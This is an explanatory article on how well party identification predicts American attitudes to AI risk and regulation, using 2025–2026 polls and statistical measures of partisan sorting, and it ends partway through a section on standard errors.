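# How Well Party Identification Predicts American Attitudes to AI Risk and Regulation

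## Party, AI risk attitudes and the meaning of sorting

Party identification is the political party a person says they belong to. In the United States it predicts opinion on many public questions, including gun control, abortion and climate change, often better than age, sex or income does. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer subject. Since 2021 pollsters have regularly asked Americans whether it worries them, whether it could cause a catastrophe, whether government should regulate it and whom they trust to do so. The party gap on such a question is the percentage of Democrats who give an answer minus the percentage of Republicans who do, so a negative gap means the answer is more common among Republicans.

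The partisan gap (Democrats minus Republicans, in percentage points) differed in size and direction across three survey questions from 2025 and 2026. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports that 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans in a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life (+1). Three months earlier, Pew had found that 36% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively (-18). In early 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said government had done "too little" to regulate AI (+24), according to *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center.

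Even polls on the same theme have found different partisan gaps. Between May 29 and June 1, 2026, the polling company YouGov (2026) found that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly, a gap of 5 points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported a gap of roughly 25 points in a late-September poll by the Associated Press and the research organization NORC, in which about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans called AI's development "too fast". Pollsters assign people to parties in different ways, ask about different kinds of attitude and recruit respondents by different methods. The policy dispute was also changing while they polled.

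### How surveys ask about party

Most American surveys ask about party in two steps. The interviewer first asks whether the person is a Republican, a Democrat, an independent or something else. Republicans and Democrats then say whether their support is strong or not very strong, and everyone else says whether they are closer to either party. The answers make a seven-point scale from strong Democrat to strong Republican, with people who are closer to neither party in the middle. The American National Election Studies, an academic survey, has used this scale since 1952.

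Leaners are independents who say they are closer to one party. How pollsters classify them matters because around four in ten American adults call themselves independents when first asked, and most of those then say they lean toward a party. Pew and Annenberg both count leaners with the party they lean toward. Pollsters who don't ask the follow-up question count them as independents.

Suppose that in a hypothetical sample, 30 people call themselves Democrats and 80% of them want stricter AI rules, while 15 more lean Democratic and 68% of those want stricter rules. Another 28 call themselves Republicans, with 50% in favor, and 14 lean Republican, with 59% in favor. Without the leaners, the gap between the parties is 30 points. Including them lowers Democratic support to 76% and raises Republican support to 53%, so the gap shrinks to 23 points even though no one has changed their mind. Counting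 leaners does not always narrow the gap. On some issues they answer much as open partisans do, and including them changes the size of the groups more than the gap between them.

When a pollster asks about party can also matter. Annenberg took each person's party from an earlier survey, so its AI questions could not have affected the answer, though a few people may have changed party in between. Other researchers do not use party identification at all. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) was written for the Institute for Family Studies, a group that has campaigned against federal limits on state AI laws. It sorted people by their vote in the 2024 presidential election, and non-voters by whether they were liberal or conservative. Many Trump voters are independents, and some Republicans did not vote, so a gap between Trump and Harris voters is closely related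 to the party gap but not the same.

### Five kinds of attitude to AI

General concern is the broadest attitude and has the longest record. In a typical question, Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The question doesn't specify what the concern is about. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old Republican in New Mexico, told the Associated Press that she feared AI would make people lazy and weaken personal connections, but that the speed of its development did not bother her. She might well count as concerned in Pew's survey, but she would not count among those who say AI is progressing too fast.

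Belief in catastrophic risk is narrower. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarizes a Politico poll of September 2026 in which 63% agreed that there is a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Someone who puts the chance at 2% could honestly call it "a real possibility." People who agree about the risk can also want opposite policies. The same respondents split over whether the country should slow down to reduce the danger, even if it might fall behind, and Trump's voters in particular gave weight to staying ahead of China.

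Support for regulation concerns what government should do. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, a Washington group, asked 1,007 likely voters about a "formal review process" for the most advanced models before their wide release. The Miami Herald reported in *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* that 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans supported it, a 12-point gap. Annenberg's "too little" question also requires people to judge how much the government has already done, and some will be thinking of who runs that government.

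Someone who badly wants AI regulated can still answer "no" when Pew asks whether they trust the United States "a lot" or "some" to regulate it effectively. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, for example, told the Associated Press that she was frustrated by the president's opposition to AI rules but did not expect the Democrats to do better. Answers also depend on which regulator the question names. When Pew asked about the European Union instead of the United States, the partisan gap changed sign, to about +21.

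Views of AI companies include how much people trust them and how far they would hold them responsible. Toscano and Stone described several kinds of harm and asked voters whether the company should face "major financial fines or penalties" for each. About 70% said yes when an AI system had given instructions to a terrorist, and 43% when it had given a student incorrect study help. Fines are also a form of regulation, so this question overlaps with the one about government's role. Asking only how much confidence people have in the companies would avoid that overlap.

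Polls and headlines often treat all five as a single thing called "worry about AI" or "support for AI safety". Combining them can hide party gaps that run in opposite directions. The gap was +12 on review before release and -18 on trust in the United States as regulator. An index that averaged the two would show a gap of -3, and party would seem hardly to matter.

### Sorting, polarization and constraint

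Sorting is a growing match between people's party and their view on an issue. It can happen even when opinion in the country as a whole does not change. Political scientists use "polarization" to mean the movement of opinions towards opposite extremes, while news reports tend to use it for any widening party gap.

Imagine a town of 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans. A pollster asks all of them about a proposed AI law, then asks again a year later.

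| View of the law | Democrats, year 1 | Republicans, year 1 | Democrats, year 2 | Republicans, year 2 | Whole town, each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | 50 | 50 | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Undecided | 20 | 20 | 15 | 25 | 40 |
| Oppose | 30 | 30 | 10 | 50 | 60 |

In the first year, knowing someone's party doesn't help in guessing their view. In the second it helps a good deal, because the party gap in support has gone from 0 to +50. The town has sorted without polarizing, since it has as many supporters, opponents and undecided people as before. A town can also polarize without sorting. If the 40 undecided people had instead all made up their minds, half for the law and half against it in each party, nobody would be undecided and the party gap would still be 0.

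The table does not show how the sorting happened. Some Democrats may have come to support the law while an equal number of Republicans turned against it. Or perhaps nobody changed their view and some people switched parties instead. The second-year figures would be the same if 25 Republican supporters had become Democrats, while 20 Democratic opponents and 5 undecided Democrats had become Republicans. Polls that interview new people each time cannot distinguish these two explanations, but a panel survey can because it interviews the same people again.

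Issue constraint is how well one of a person's opinions predicts another. The political scientist Philip Converse made the idea central to the study of public opinion in 1964, when he argued that constraint is much weaker among most voters than among politicians. Suppose that 100 people in the town also want heavy fines for AI companies. If 50 of them are among the law's 100 supporters and 50 are not, the two opinions are unrelated. If 90 are among the supporters, constraint is strong.

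Constraint need not follow party lines. Worried Republicans and worried Democrats may both want rules while relaxed members of both parties do not. Annenberg's survey shows some sign of this pattern. Among those who expected AI's impact to be very negative, 83% said government had done too little, compared with 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. This 40-point gap is larger than the 24-point gap between the parties on the same question. The comparison somewhat exaggerates constraint, because it includes only people at the two ends of the impact scale, whereas the two parties, counting independents who lean towards one of them, include most of the public.

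### Probability panels and opt-in panels

Most pollsters now keep a panel, a standing group of people who have agreed to answer surveys, and draw a sample from it for each poll. Few still telephone strangers at random.

For a probability panel, the pollster chooses whom to invite. Pew starts from a random sample of residential addresses, which gives nearly every American adult some chance of selection, and uses telephone interviews for those who do not answer online. NORC's AmeriSpeak, which supplied the 2,140 adults in the September 2026 poll, is also a probability panel. For an opt-in panel, such as YouGov's, people volunteer, often after seeing an advertisement or an offer of small rewards. The company then selects and weights them so that the sample resembles the population in age, sex, race, education and usually past vote.

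Random recruitment gives a pollster a mathematical basis for the margin of error, but some bias can remain because many of the households that Pew or NORC invites decline to join. A pollster who uses volunteers has to assume that, after weighting, people who join survey panels think like those who do not. That assumption is somewhat doubtful for questions about AI, because volunteers for online surveys may be more at ease with technology than other people of the same age and education, and the usual weights would not correct for that difference.

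The bias distorts party gaps less than overall percentages if it is about equal in both parties. But careless answering, which pollsters see more often among paid volunteers, shrinks the gaps. If one in ten people in each party picks an answer at random, a true gap of 20 points is measured as 18.

An effect of that size is far too small to explain the difference between YouGov's +5 and the Associated Press's +25. YouGov's own figure also changed within weeks. In its May 9–11 poll, 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans said AI was moving too fast, a gap of +9 (YouGov, 2026). The Associated Press poll came almost four months after the second YouGov poll, so a real change in opinion may explain part of the difference.

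### Federal events that could have told voters where the parties stand

A party cue is a signal of where a party or its leaders stand, which supporters may then follow. On AI, voters had few such signals before late 2023. The main federal events since then are these:

- October 30, 2023. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, an instruction to federal agencies that needed no vote in Congress. The first of the eight principles that the White House set out in it was that AI must be safe and secure, with standardized evaluations of AI systems.
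- January 20, 2025. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). It was one of 78 orders and memoranda that he canceled at a stroke, most of which had nothing to do with AI.
- July 1, 2025. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from the Republican budget bill. The amendment came from a Democrat, Maria Cantwell, and a Republican, Marsha Blackburn, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. White House technology advisers had backed the moratorium, as Bloomberg Government noted in *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025).
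- December 11, 2025. Trump moved against state AI laws by executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, tied some federal broadband money to states' AI rules, and asked his advisers to draft a bill that would override conflicting state laws. The bill was to leave state child-safety protections alone.
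- June 2, 2026. Trump ordered agencies to design a voluntary scheme for the most advanced models, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Developers could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing a model to other trusted partners. The order ruled out reading this section as authority for mandatory licensing.
- November 3, 2026. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections, as Landers (2026), in *Midterm voters rebuke Trump, handing Democrats both chambers of Congress*, reported. They took at least 54 Senate seats and about 255 House seats by the count that Mesa (2026), in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*, gave the next morning.

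For most of this period, neither party offered voters a clear position on AI regulation. Trump fairly consistently favored light federal rules, with none that bind developers before release, but his party did not always follow him. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the moratorium, and nearly every Republican senator voted to strike it. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a split among Democrats in June 2026 between those seeking a compromise with Republicans and those who wanted sweeping regulation.

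The contrast sharpened after the midterms. Claims Journal reported in *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) that Democratic lawmakers said they would introduce bills to require independent testing of advanced systems and clarify when companies are liable for harm, while Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. The Associated Press interviews ended on September 28, five weeks before the vote. About four in ten Americans then trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party would handle it better.

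## Measuring how well party predicts an opinion

Party can look almost irrelevant to views on AI regulation or almost decisive, depending on the question and the statistic. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey of February and March 2026, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans said government had done "too little" to regulate AI. When asked whether Kamala Harris would have done a better or worse job of regulating AI had she been president instead of Donald Trump, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said "better".

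The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in May, gives the full answers to both questions. An August edition with the same title assigns a few people to different parties and has 654 Democrats and 510 Republicans. Multiplying the percentages by those numbers gives the counts below, which are approximate because Annenberg weighted the percentages but not the head counts.

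| Answer | Democrats | Republicans | Both parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation question: "too little" | 504 | 270 | 774 |
| Regulation question: any other answer | 150 | 240 | 390 |
| Harris question: "better" | 477 | 41 | 518 |
| Harris question: any other answer | 177 | 469 | 646 |

Eight common measures of association give these results:

| Measure | No relation | Perfect match | Regulation question | Harris question |
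|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party gap (points) | 0 | 100 | +24 | +65 |
| Odds ratio | 1 | infinite | 3.0 | 31 |
| Phi | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Variance explained (R²) | 0% | 100% | 6% | 42% |
| Area under the curve | 0.5 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.825 |
| Overlap | 100% | 0% | 76% | 35% |
| Improvement over guessing | 0% | 100% | 0% | 58% |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0 | about 1 | 0.05 | 0.34 |

### Party gap, odds ratio and phi

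Written as a formula, the party gap is:

gap = p(D) − p(R)

Here p(D) and p(R) are the shares of Democrats and Republicans who gave a given answer. Anyone can calculate the gap from a published table, but the result depends on which answers the analyst groups together. On the regulation question, the gap is +24 points for "too little", −25 for "about the right amount" and +2 for "too much". Fewer than one in ten people in either party thought government had done too much, so the parties mainly disagree about whether it has done enough, which the 24-point gap alone doesn't show.

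The odds ratio compares odds instead of percentages. The odds of an answer are the number of people who give it divided by the number who don't:

odds ratio = [p(D) ÷ (1 − p(D))] ÷ [p(R) ÷ (1 − p(R))]

On the regulation question, the odds are 504 ÷ 150 = 3.36 among Democrats and 270 ÷ 240 = 1.125 among Republicans, so the odds ratio is 3.36 ÷ 1.125, or about 3.0. On the Harris question, the odds are 2.69 and 0.087, a ratio of about 31. The odds ratio does not depend on how many people belong to each party, and it can be estimated directly with logistic regression, the usual method for yes-or-no answers.

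Democrats were 77 ÷ 53 = 1.45 times as likely as Republicans to say "too little", though readers often misread an odds ratio of 3 as "three times as likely". The same percentage-point gap also produces a larger odds ratio when an answer is rare. A 10-point gap gives an odds ratio of 1.5 when support is 55% in one party and 45% in the other, but 6.7 when support is 12% and 2%.

Phi is the ordinary correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no variables. Let *a* and *b* be the Democrats who do and do not give the answer, and *c* and *d* the Republicans who do and do not:

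phi = (ad − bc) ÷ √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

For the regulation question:

- ad − bc = 504 × 240 − 150 × 270 = 80,460
- √(654 × 510 × 774 × 390) ≈ 317,300
- phi ≈ 80,460 ÷ 317,300 ≈ 0.25

For the Harris question, the same steps give 216,456 ÷ 334,100, or about 0.65.

Phi is close to the party gap, written as a decimal, when the two parties are about equal in size and the answers split fairly evenly, which makes it easy to check. It differs more from the gap when nearly everyone gives the same answer. With equal parties, the hypothetical 12% and 2% would give a phi of about 0.20, twice the gap of 0.10.

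The maximum possible phi also depends on how many people belong to each party and how many gave each answer. On the regulation question, 774 people said "too little", but the sample has only 654 Democrats, so at least 120 Republicans must have given that answer. Even if every Democrat had given it too, phi could not have exceeded 0.80.

### Variance explained

Squaring phi gives R², the share of the variation in answers that party accounts for. That share is about 6% for the regulation question (0.254²) and 42% for the Harris question (0.648²).

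The same figures can be calculated from the variance of the answers. If "too little" counts as 1 and every other answer as 0, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share who said "too little". The variance is 0.223 for the two parties together but averages 0.208 within each party, because party members agree with each other slightly more than with everyone else. The reduction of about 0.014 is 6% of the total. On the Harris question, the variance drops from 0.247 to 0.143.

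A small R² can make a politically important difference between the parties look trivial. If three-quarters of one party and half of the other want a law, party explains only 6% of the variation in opinion, yet the law is in a very different political position from one both parties want equally. People also answer survey questions unreliably, which lowers R² for any predictor.

Even specialists sometimes confuse a correlation with its square. Baldassarri and Gelman (2008), in *Partisans without Constraint*, found an average correlation of 0.17 between party and opinions on political issues, and wrote that party predicts 17% of people's opinions. But squaring 0.17 gives about 3%, which is the share of the variance in opinions that a correlation of that size explains.

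Leaving out independents makes party look like a better predictor, because their party label reveals the least about their opinions. Including them as a third group makes little difference in this survey. R² stays near 6% for the regulation question and falls from 42% to about 39% for the Harris question.

### Area under the curve and overlap

The area under the curve takes its name from a graph that statisticians use to judge medical tests, but its meaning is simple. Pick a Democrat and a Republican at random and ask how often the Democrat's answer is the more typically Democratic of the two, counting ties as half. For a yes-or-no answer:

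area under the curve = 0.5 + gap ÷ 2

On the regulation question, only the Democrat says "too little" in 0.77 × 0.47 = 36% of pairs of one Democrat and one Republican, and only the Republican does in 0.23 × 0.53 = 12%. They agree in the other 52%. Adding half of that 52% to the 36% gives 62%, which is a weaker result than it sounds because a coin toss would give 50%.

The measure is more useful for questions with several ordered answers. The Harris question had five, from "much better" to "much worse". Using all five and excluding people who didn't know raises the area from 0.825 to about 0.91. The two-way split treats a Democrat who said "about the same" and a Republican who said "much worse" as a tie, though the Democrat's answer was more favorable to Harris.

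Some researchers reverse the comparison by picking one person who said "too little" and one who did not, and asking how often the first is the Democrat. This gives 0.63 for the regulation question and 0.82 for the Harris question, so the direction hardly matters here, though it can when one answer is rare.

Overlap adds up, answer by answer, the smaller of the two parties' shares:

overlap = Σ min[p(D), p(R)]

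For the regulation question, the overlap is 53% ("too little") plus 23% (anything else), or 76%. For the Harris question, it is 8% plus 27%, or 35%, and it stays at about 35% when all five Harris answers are used. When there are only two answers, overlap is 100 minus the gap between the parties. Unlike the area under the curve, overlap ignores the order of the answers, so it treats "slightly worse" and "much worse" as no closer to each other than any other two answers.

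The political scientists Matthew Levendusky and Jeremy Pope built a measure of this kind to compare states that vote Republican with states that vote Democratic. They argue in their abstract, which appears in Discover's *Red States vs. Blue States*, that a difference between two averages can't by itself show whether two groups are polarized, because their members may still mostly hold the same views. According to BYU News' *Voters in red states and blue states virtually the same*, the chance that a random red-state citizen is more liberal than a random blue-state citizen was 46% on economic issues and 51% on social issues. A chance of 50% would mean that knowing their states doesn't help predict which of them is more liberal. State is a much weaker guide than party, since every state has many supporters of both parties.

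### Guesses and information

Suppose someone has to guess each person's answer. Without knowing anything else, the best guess is always the most common answer. Improvement over guessing, which statisticians call lambda, is the share of mistakes that knowing party would remove:

lambda = (mistakes without party − mistakes with party) ÷ mistakes without party

On the regulation question, guessing "too little" for everyone is wrong 390 times, for 150 Democrats and 240 Republicans. Knowing each person's party does not reduce these errors, because "too little" is the best guess for both parties. Even among Republicans, 53% gave that answer.

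On the Harris question, the best single guess for everyone is "not better", which is wrong 518 times. A guesser who knows each person's party says "better" for Democrats and "not better" for Republicans, and makes 177 + 41 = 218 mistakes. Knowing party therefore avoids 300 of the 518 mistakes, or 58%.

Lambda helps avoid overstating how well party predicts an opinion. It shows that nobody can tell from party registration who thinks government has done too little. But lambda is zero whenever majorities of both parties give the same answer, however large the gap between them. If 95% of Democrats and 51% of Republicans gave some answer, lambda would be zero, while phi would be about 0.5.

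Mutual information avoids this problem because it counts any change in the odds, even one that leaves the best guess the same. It is based on entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of uncertainty.

entropy = −Σ p log₂ p

mutual information = entropy of the answers − average entropy within each party

The answers to the regulation question have an entropy of 0.920 bits. The entropy is 0.777 bits among Democrats and 0.998 among Republicans, who are almost evenly split. The average of the two, weighted by party size, is 0.874. Knowing a person's party therefore removes about 0.05 bits, or 5% of the uncertainty. On the Harris question, it removes 0.34 of 0.99 bits, or 34%.

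This measure works for answers that have no natural order, such as whether Washington or the states should take the lead on AI. However, few people find bits intuitive, and in a small sample with many possible answers, chance differences between the parties will look like information.

Party predicts answers to the Harris question far better than answers to the regulation question on all eight measures. Depending on the measure, descriptions of the weaker relationship range from "Democrats have three times the odds" to "party is no help". The party gap and phi are the most practical pair for comparing polls because they need only percentages and party sizes, which most pollsters publish.

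None of the eight measures shows what a question is measuring. The Harris question also names Trump, so it mostly measures which side people are on, and its 65-point gap is poor evidence of what Democrats and Republicans want done about AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center presented that gap as a sign of relatively low polarization, which was fair by its own comparison. Of the eight policy areas it asked about, AI had the smallest gap, compared with 75 or 76 points on the economy, inflation and immigration, and the most "about the same" answers, at 24%.

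### Party alongside age, education and ideology

Party goes together with other traits. In recent years Democrats have been younger on average than Republicans, more often women and more likely to have a degree. Researchers use regression to separate party from these traits. In its simplest form, a regression of the regulation question on party is:

answer = a + b × Democrat + error

The answer is 1 for "too little" and 0 otherwise, and "Democrat" is 1 for Democrats and 0 for Republicans. The raw party coefficient *b* is then 0.24, the party gap again. Adding controls gives:

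answer = a + b′ × Democrat + c₁ × age + c₂ × woman + c₃ × degree + c₄ × liberal + error

The adjusted coefficient *b′* is the estimated gap between Democrats and Republicans of the same age, gender, education and ideology. It is usually smaller than the raw coefficient, but it can be larger. In Annenberg's survey, 73% of people aged 65 and over said "too little", compared with 57% of those aged 30 to 49. If the Republicans were older than the Democrats, their age would have raised their support and hidden part of the party gap. Comparing people of the same age would then show a larger gap.

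Ideology is harder to handle. Consider an invented sample that matches the real party percentages on the regulation question, in which everyone is either liberal or conservative:

| Ideology | Democrats | Share saying "too little" | Republicans | Share saying "too little" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 150 | 84% | 50 | 74% |
| Conservative | 50 | 56% | 150 | 46% |
| Everyone | 200 | 77% | 200 | 53% |

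The raw gap between the parties is 24 points. The gap is 10 points among liberals and 10 among conservatives, so the adjusted gap is 10. The other 14 points arise because liberals in either party are 28 points more supportive than conservatives, and the liberal share is 50 points higher among the Democrats (75%) than among the Republicans (25%), which gives 28 × 0.5 = 14.

The effect on variance explained is even larger. Party alone explains 6.3% of the variance in this sample, ideology alone 12.0%, and the two together 12.8%, so party adds only 0.8 percentage points once ideology is in the model. A researcher could truthfully report either that party explains 6% of the variance or that it adds less than 1 percentage point to what ideology explains. Ideology also explains most of the variance that party explains, and the regression can't show which of them is responsible for that overlap.

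Whether to control for ideology depends on whether people's ideology or their party came first. Some people are liberals who chose the Democratic Party because of their ideology and want AI regulated for the same reason. For them, controlling for ideology rightly removes a link that party did not create. Others grew up as Democrats, came to call themselves liberal because Democrats do, and adopted the party's usual view of regulation. Party affects their opinions partly through ideology, so controlling for ideology removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

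Both paths seem to be common. Abramowitz (2021), in *Peak Polarization?*, cites research finding that ideology now shapes party about as much as party shapes ideology. In his own results, white college graduates rated Trump much lower than other white Americans did in 2020, but the difference nearly disappeared among people with similar views on the issues. Abramowitz concluded that education affected feelings about Trump mainly through ideology. A coefficient that shrinks when a control is added therefore doesn't show that the variable has no effect.

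The raw figure is the right measure of how well party predicts an opinion. Adjusting it for age, gender and education shows whether party is only a proxy for those traits. Adjusting for ideology as well shows whether party still matters among people with similar political views, and it may hardly matter even on an issue that sharply divides the parties.

Logistic regression coefficients, which are the logarithms of odds ratios, can change when researchers add a control, even if it is unrelated to party. Differences in predicted percentages are safer to compare.

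### How political scientists measure sorting

Academic work on sorting is mostly about change over decades and across many issues. DiMaggio, Evans and Bryson (1996), in *Have Americans' Social Attitudes Become More Polarized?*, set out four dimensions of polarization, each with its own statistic:

- Dispersion is how far apart opinions lie. Its measure is the variance, Σ(x − m)² ÷ (N − 1), where m is the average answer and N the number of people.
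- Bimodality is how far opinions cluster in two separate camps. Its measure is kurtosis, Σ(x − m)⁴ ÷ (N × s⁴) − 3, where s is the standard deviation. It is 0 for a bell curve and approaches −2 for two equal camps with nobody between them.
- Constraint is how closely opinions on different questions go together. Its measure is Cronbach's alpha, [n ÷ (n − 1)] × [1 − (sum of the variances of the n questions ÷ variance of their total)].
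- Consolidation is how closely opinions follow social groups, including parties. The three sociologists compared the groups' average answers and also the kurtosis within each group, on the view that a group split down the middle is in no position to fight another.

They applied these measures to about 20 years of data from two large academic surveys, the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies. They found little polarization of any kind on most social issues, but opinion on abortion had polarized and the differences between Democrats and Republicans had grown.

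Most published AI polls permit only the last of the four comparisons. A table that reduces answers to "support" and "oppose" can't show whether people have moved away from the middle, and DiMaggio and colleagues thought two-answer questions were poorly suited to tracking polarization except between groups.

Even their finding on abortion depended on the statistical method. Answers about abortion came on a four-step scale, and *Culture Wars and Opinion Polarization* (2001) objected that the statistics treated the steps as equally far apart. Methods that used only the order of the answers gave little support for growing polarization. The broader result held up better. *Have Americans' Attitudes Become More Polarized?* (Evans, 2003) used more years of data and again found little sign of general polarization.

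Baldassarri and Gelman turned to correlations. For 47 issues in the American National Election Studies between 1972 and 2004, they correlated people's answers with their place on the seven-point party scale. They then fitted a separate line to each issue:

r(i, t) = a(i) + b(i) × t + error

Here r(i, t) is the correlation between party and opinion on issue *i* at time *t*, in decades. The average correlation was 0.17, and about two-thirds of issues lay between 0.09 and 0.25. Economic issues were the most partisan and foreign policy the least. The correlations rose by about 0.05 a decade on average.

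By that standard, a phi of 0.25 on the regulation question would have put AI regulation near the top of the usual range for political issues in the late twentieth century. The comparison is rough because phi compares only two groups and two answers, and because party has become a better predictor of opinion on most issues since 2004.

Baldassarri and Gelman also correlated the issues with one another, to test whether voters had become more ideological or the parties had become easier to tell apart. More ideological voters should have produced stronger correlations between issues, while clearer parties should have strengthened only the correlations between party and issues. They found no increase in the correlations between issues comparable to the rise in those between party and issues, and concluded that voters had re-sorted themselves between clearer parties. Even after this sorting, few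 voters held a complete set of party views. In 2004, only 6% of respondents were Republicans who called themselves conservative and took conservative positions on abortion, affirmative action and health insurance.

The fullest account of how this happens is Levendusky's *The Partisan Sort* (2009). He argues that politicians moved apart first, and voters then brought their party and their views into line, mostly without becoming more extreme. It is important to his argument that voters could see the change, and he shows in an appendix that growing shares of the public saw important differences between the parties and could correctly place Democrats to the left and Republicans to the right.

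Voters whose party and views conflict can change either one. Fiorina notes in *The Political Parties Have Sorted* that the evidence so far suggests they more often change their views, although one study of abortion found more people switching parties. Sorting can also happen without anyone changing, as older voters with mixed views die and younger ones with more consistent views replace them.

Later data have weakened part of Baldassarri and Gelman's conclusion. A 2021 study by the sociologists Austin Kozlowski and James Murphy extended the series to 2016. Kozlowski described an early version on a Niskanen Center podcast, *The American Public's Growing Ideological Sophistication* (Grossmann 2019). After 2004 the correlation between party and opinion rose faster than before, and the correlations between issues, which had been low for decades, rose as well. The largest jump came in 2012, before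 Trump ran for president, and it extended to people without a college education. New issues such as AI therefore now reach an electorate whose opinions on different issues are more closely correlated than they were 20 years ago.

### The dispute between Fiorina and Abramowitz

Morris Fiorina of Stanford and Alan Abramowitz of Emory University have argued since the 2000s over whether the American public has polarized. They agree on much of the data, including that party and opinion match more closely than in the 1970s, but disagree about what to call this change, how far it has gone and whether the political center has shrunk.

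Fiorina uses "polarization" only when the middle loses people to both extremes, so he looks at the distribution of opinion across the whole public. Fiorina, Abrams and Pope's *Polarization in the American Public* examined six issues that the American National Election Studies tracked from 1984 to 2004. Both ends gained at the expense of the exact center on just one of them, whether government should guarantee jobs and living standards. The changes were tiny, with the center losing two points, the left gaining three and the right gaining four. On most of the other issues, the public as a whole moved left or right. The paper also cites Pew surveys in which the average party gap on 40 political and social issues grew only from 10 to 14 points between 1987 and 2007.

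They reject votes and approval ratings as evidence because a voter whose positions never change will still vote more predictably once one candidate is clearly liberal and the other clearly conservative. The Harris question is open to a similar objection, since answers to it could shift when the politicians change, even if nobody's view of AI has changed.

Abramowitz mainly measures correlations and how many issues line up with party. In *America's Polarized Public* (The American Interest, 2013), he reported that the correlation between party and ideology among voters rose from 0.36 in 1972 to 0.66 in 2008. He later found that in the public as a whole it rose from 0.36 in 1984 to 0.68 in 2020. He called that almost five times as much shared variance, but squaring the correlations gives about three and a half times. He also combined dozens of questions, on subjects from immigration to climate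 change, into one scale that had a correlation of 0.76 with party. About 85% of each party's supporters were on their party's side of the scale's center.

Part of that figure comes from the method. Averaging many questions cancels out careless answers to any one of them, so a scale will nearly always correlate with party more strongly than its parts do. Abramowitz also left out issues on which party leaders did not clearly disagree, such as trade. AI regulation would probably have been left out for the same reason for most of the period since 2021. The phi of 0.25 for one AI question is a third of his 0.76, but this doesn't show that AI is only a third as partisan as American politics in general.

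Some of Abramowitz's evidence meets Fiorina's definition. Among voters, the share who placed themselves at the exact center of the ideology scale fell from 35% in 1972 to 27% in 2008, while the share at or next to either end rose from 29% to 46%. Fiorina replies in *Has the American Public Polarized?* that moderates fell by only about eight points among all adults in the same survey, mostly because fewer people said they didn't know. He adds that the General Social Survey shows no drop. People with little interest in politics had also become less likely to agree to an interview, which would make the public look more opinionated than it was. Fiorina has the better case about the public as a whole up to about 2012, while Abramowitz has the better case about voters and about the growing consistency of opinions, which later work by Kozlowski and Murphy supports.

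Abramowitz and Fiorina used the same survey's results on abortion to support opposing arguments about how divided Americans are. In 2008, 70% of liberal voters and 23% of conservative voters held that abortion should always be a personal choice, which Abramowitz took as proof of a deep division. Fiorina compared strong partisans instead, and found that half of strong Democrats and 22% of strong Republicans chose that answer, a gap of 28 points. More than a third of each group was closer to the other party's position than to its own. The 2026 party gap on the regulation question is nearly as large, at 24 points, even though it includes weak partisans and leaners.

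Sorting may have serious effects even if Fiorina is right about the center. Mason (2015) argues that the growing match between party and ideology has itself increased social polarization, the hostility and bias that partisans show toward the other side. Sorting can also happen slowly. The parties' convention delegates had begun to diverge on abortion before the Supreme Court decided Roe v. Wade in 1973, but by Fiorina's account ordinary Democrats and Republicans did not begin to separate until after 1992.

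## Telling real change in the party gap from noise

If sorting on AI is as slow as it was on abortion, the party gap may grow by only a few points a year, and most polls are too small to detect that. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked its regulation question in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. The share answering "too little" rose from 77% to 80% among Democrats and from 53% to 58% among Republicans, so the gap went from +24 to +22 points. With samples of that size, chance alone could easily produce a change in the gap four times as large.

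### The standard error of a gap and of a change in the gap

The standard error of a poll result is the typical distance, through the luck of who was interviewed, between that result and the one a pollster would get by asking everyone. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives the usual margin of error, which should cover the true figure in 95 polls out of 100. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people:

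variance of p = p(1 − p) ÷ n

standard error = √variance

The Democrats and Republicans in a poll are different people, so the chance errors in the two parties' percentages are independent. The variance of the party gap is therefore the sum of the two percentages' variances. Franklin (2002) explains this rule for two separate polls in *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls*.

Weighting makes the error larger. Graduates, for example, made up 52% of the people who answered an Annenberg survey in May 2024 but only 36% of adult citizens, so each graduate had to count for less and each non-graduate for more. Su, Boote and Olzinski (2024), in *Institutions of Democracy National Panel*, measure the cost with the design effect, where *w* is each person's weight:

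design effect = n × Σw² ÷ (Σw)²

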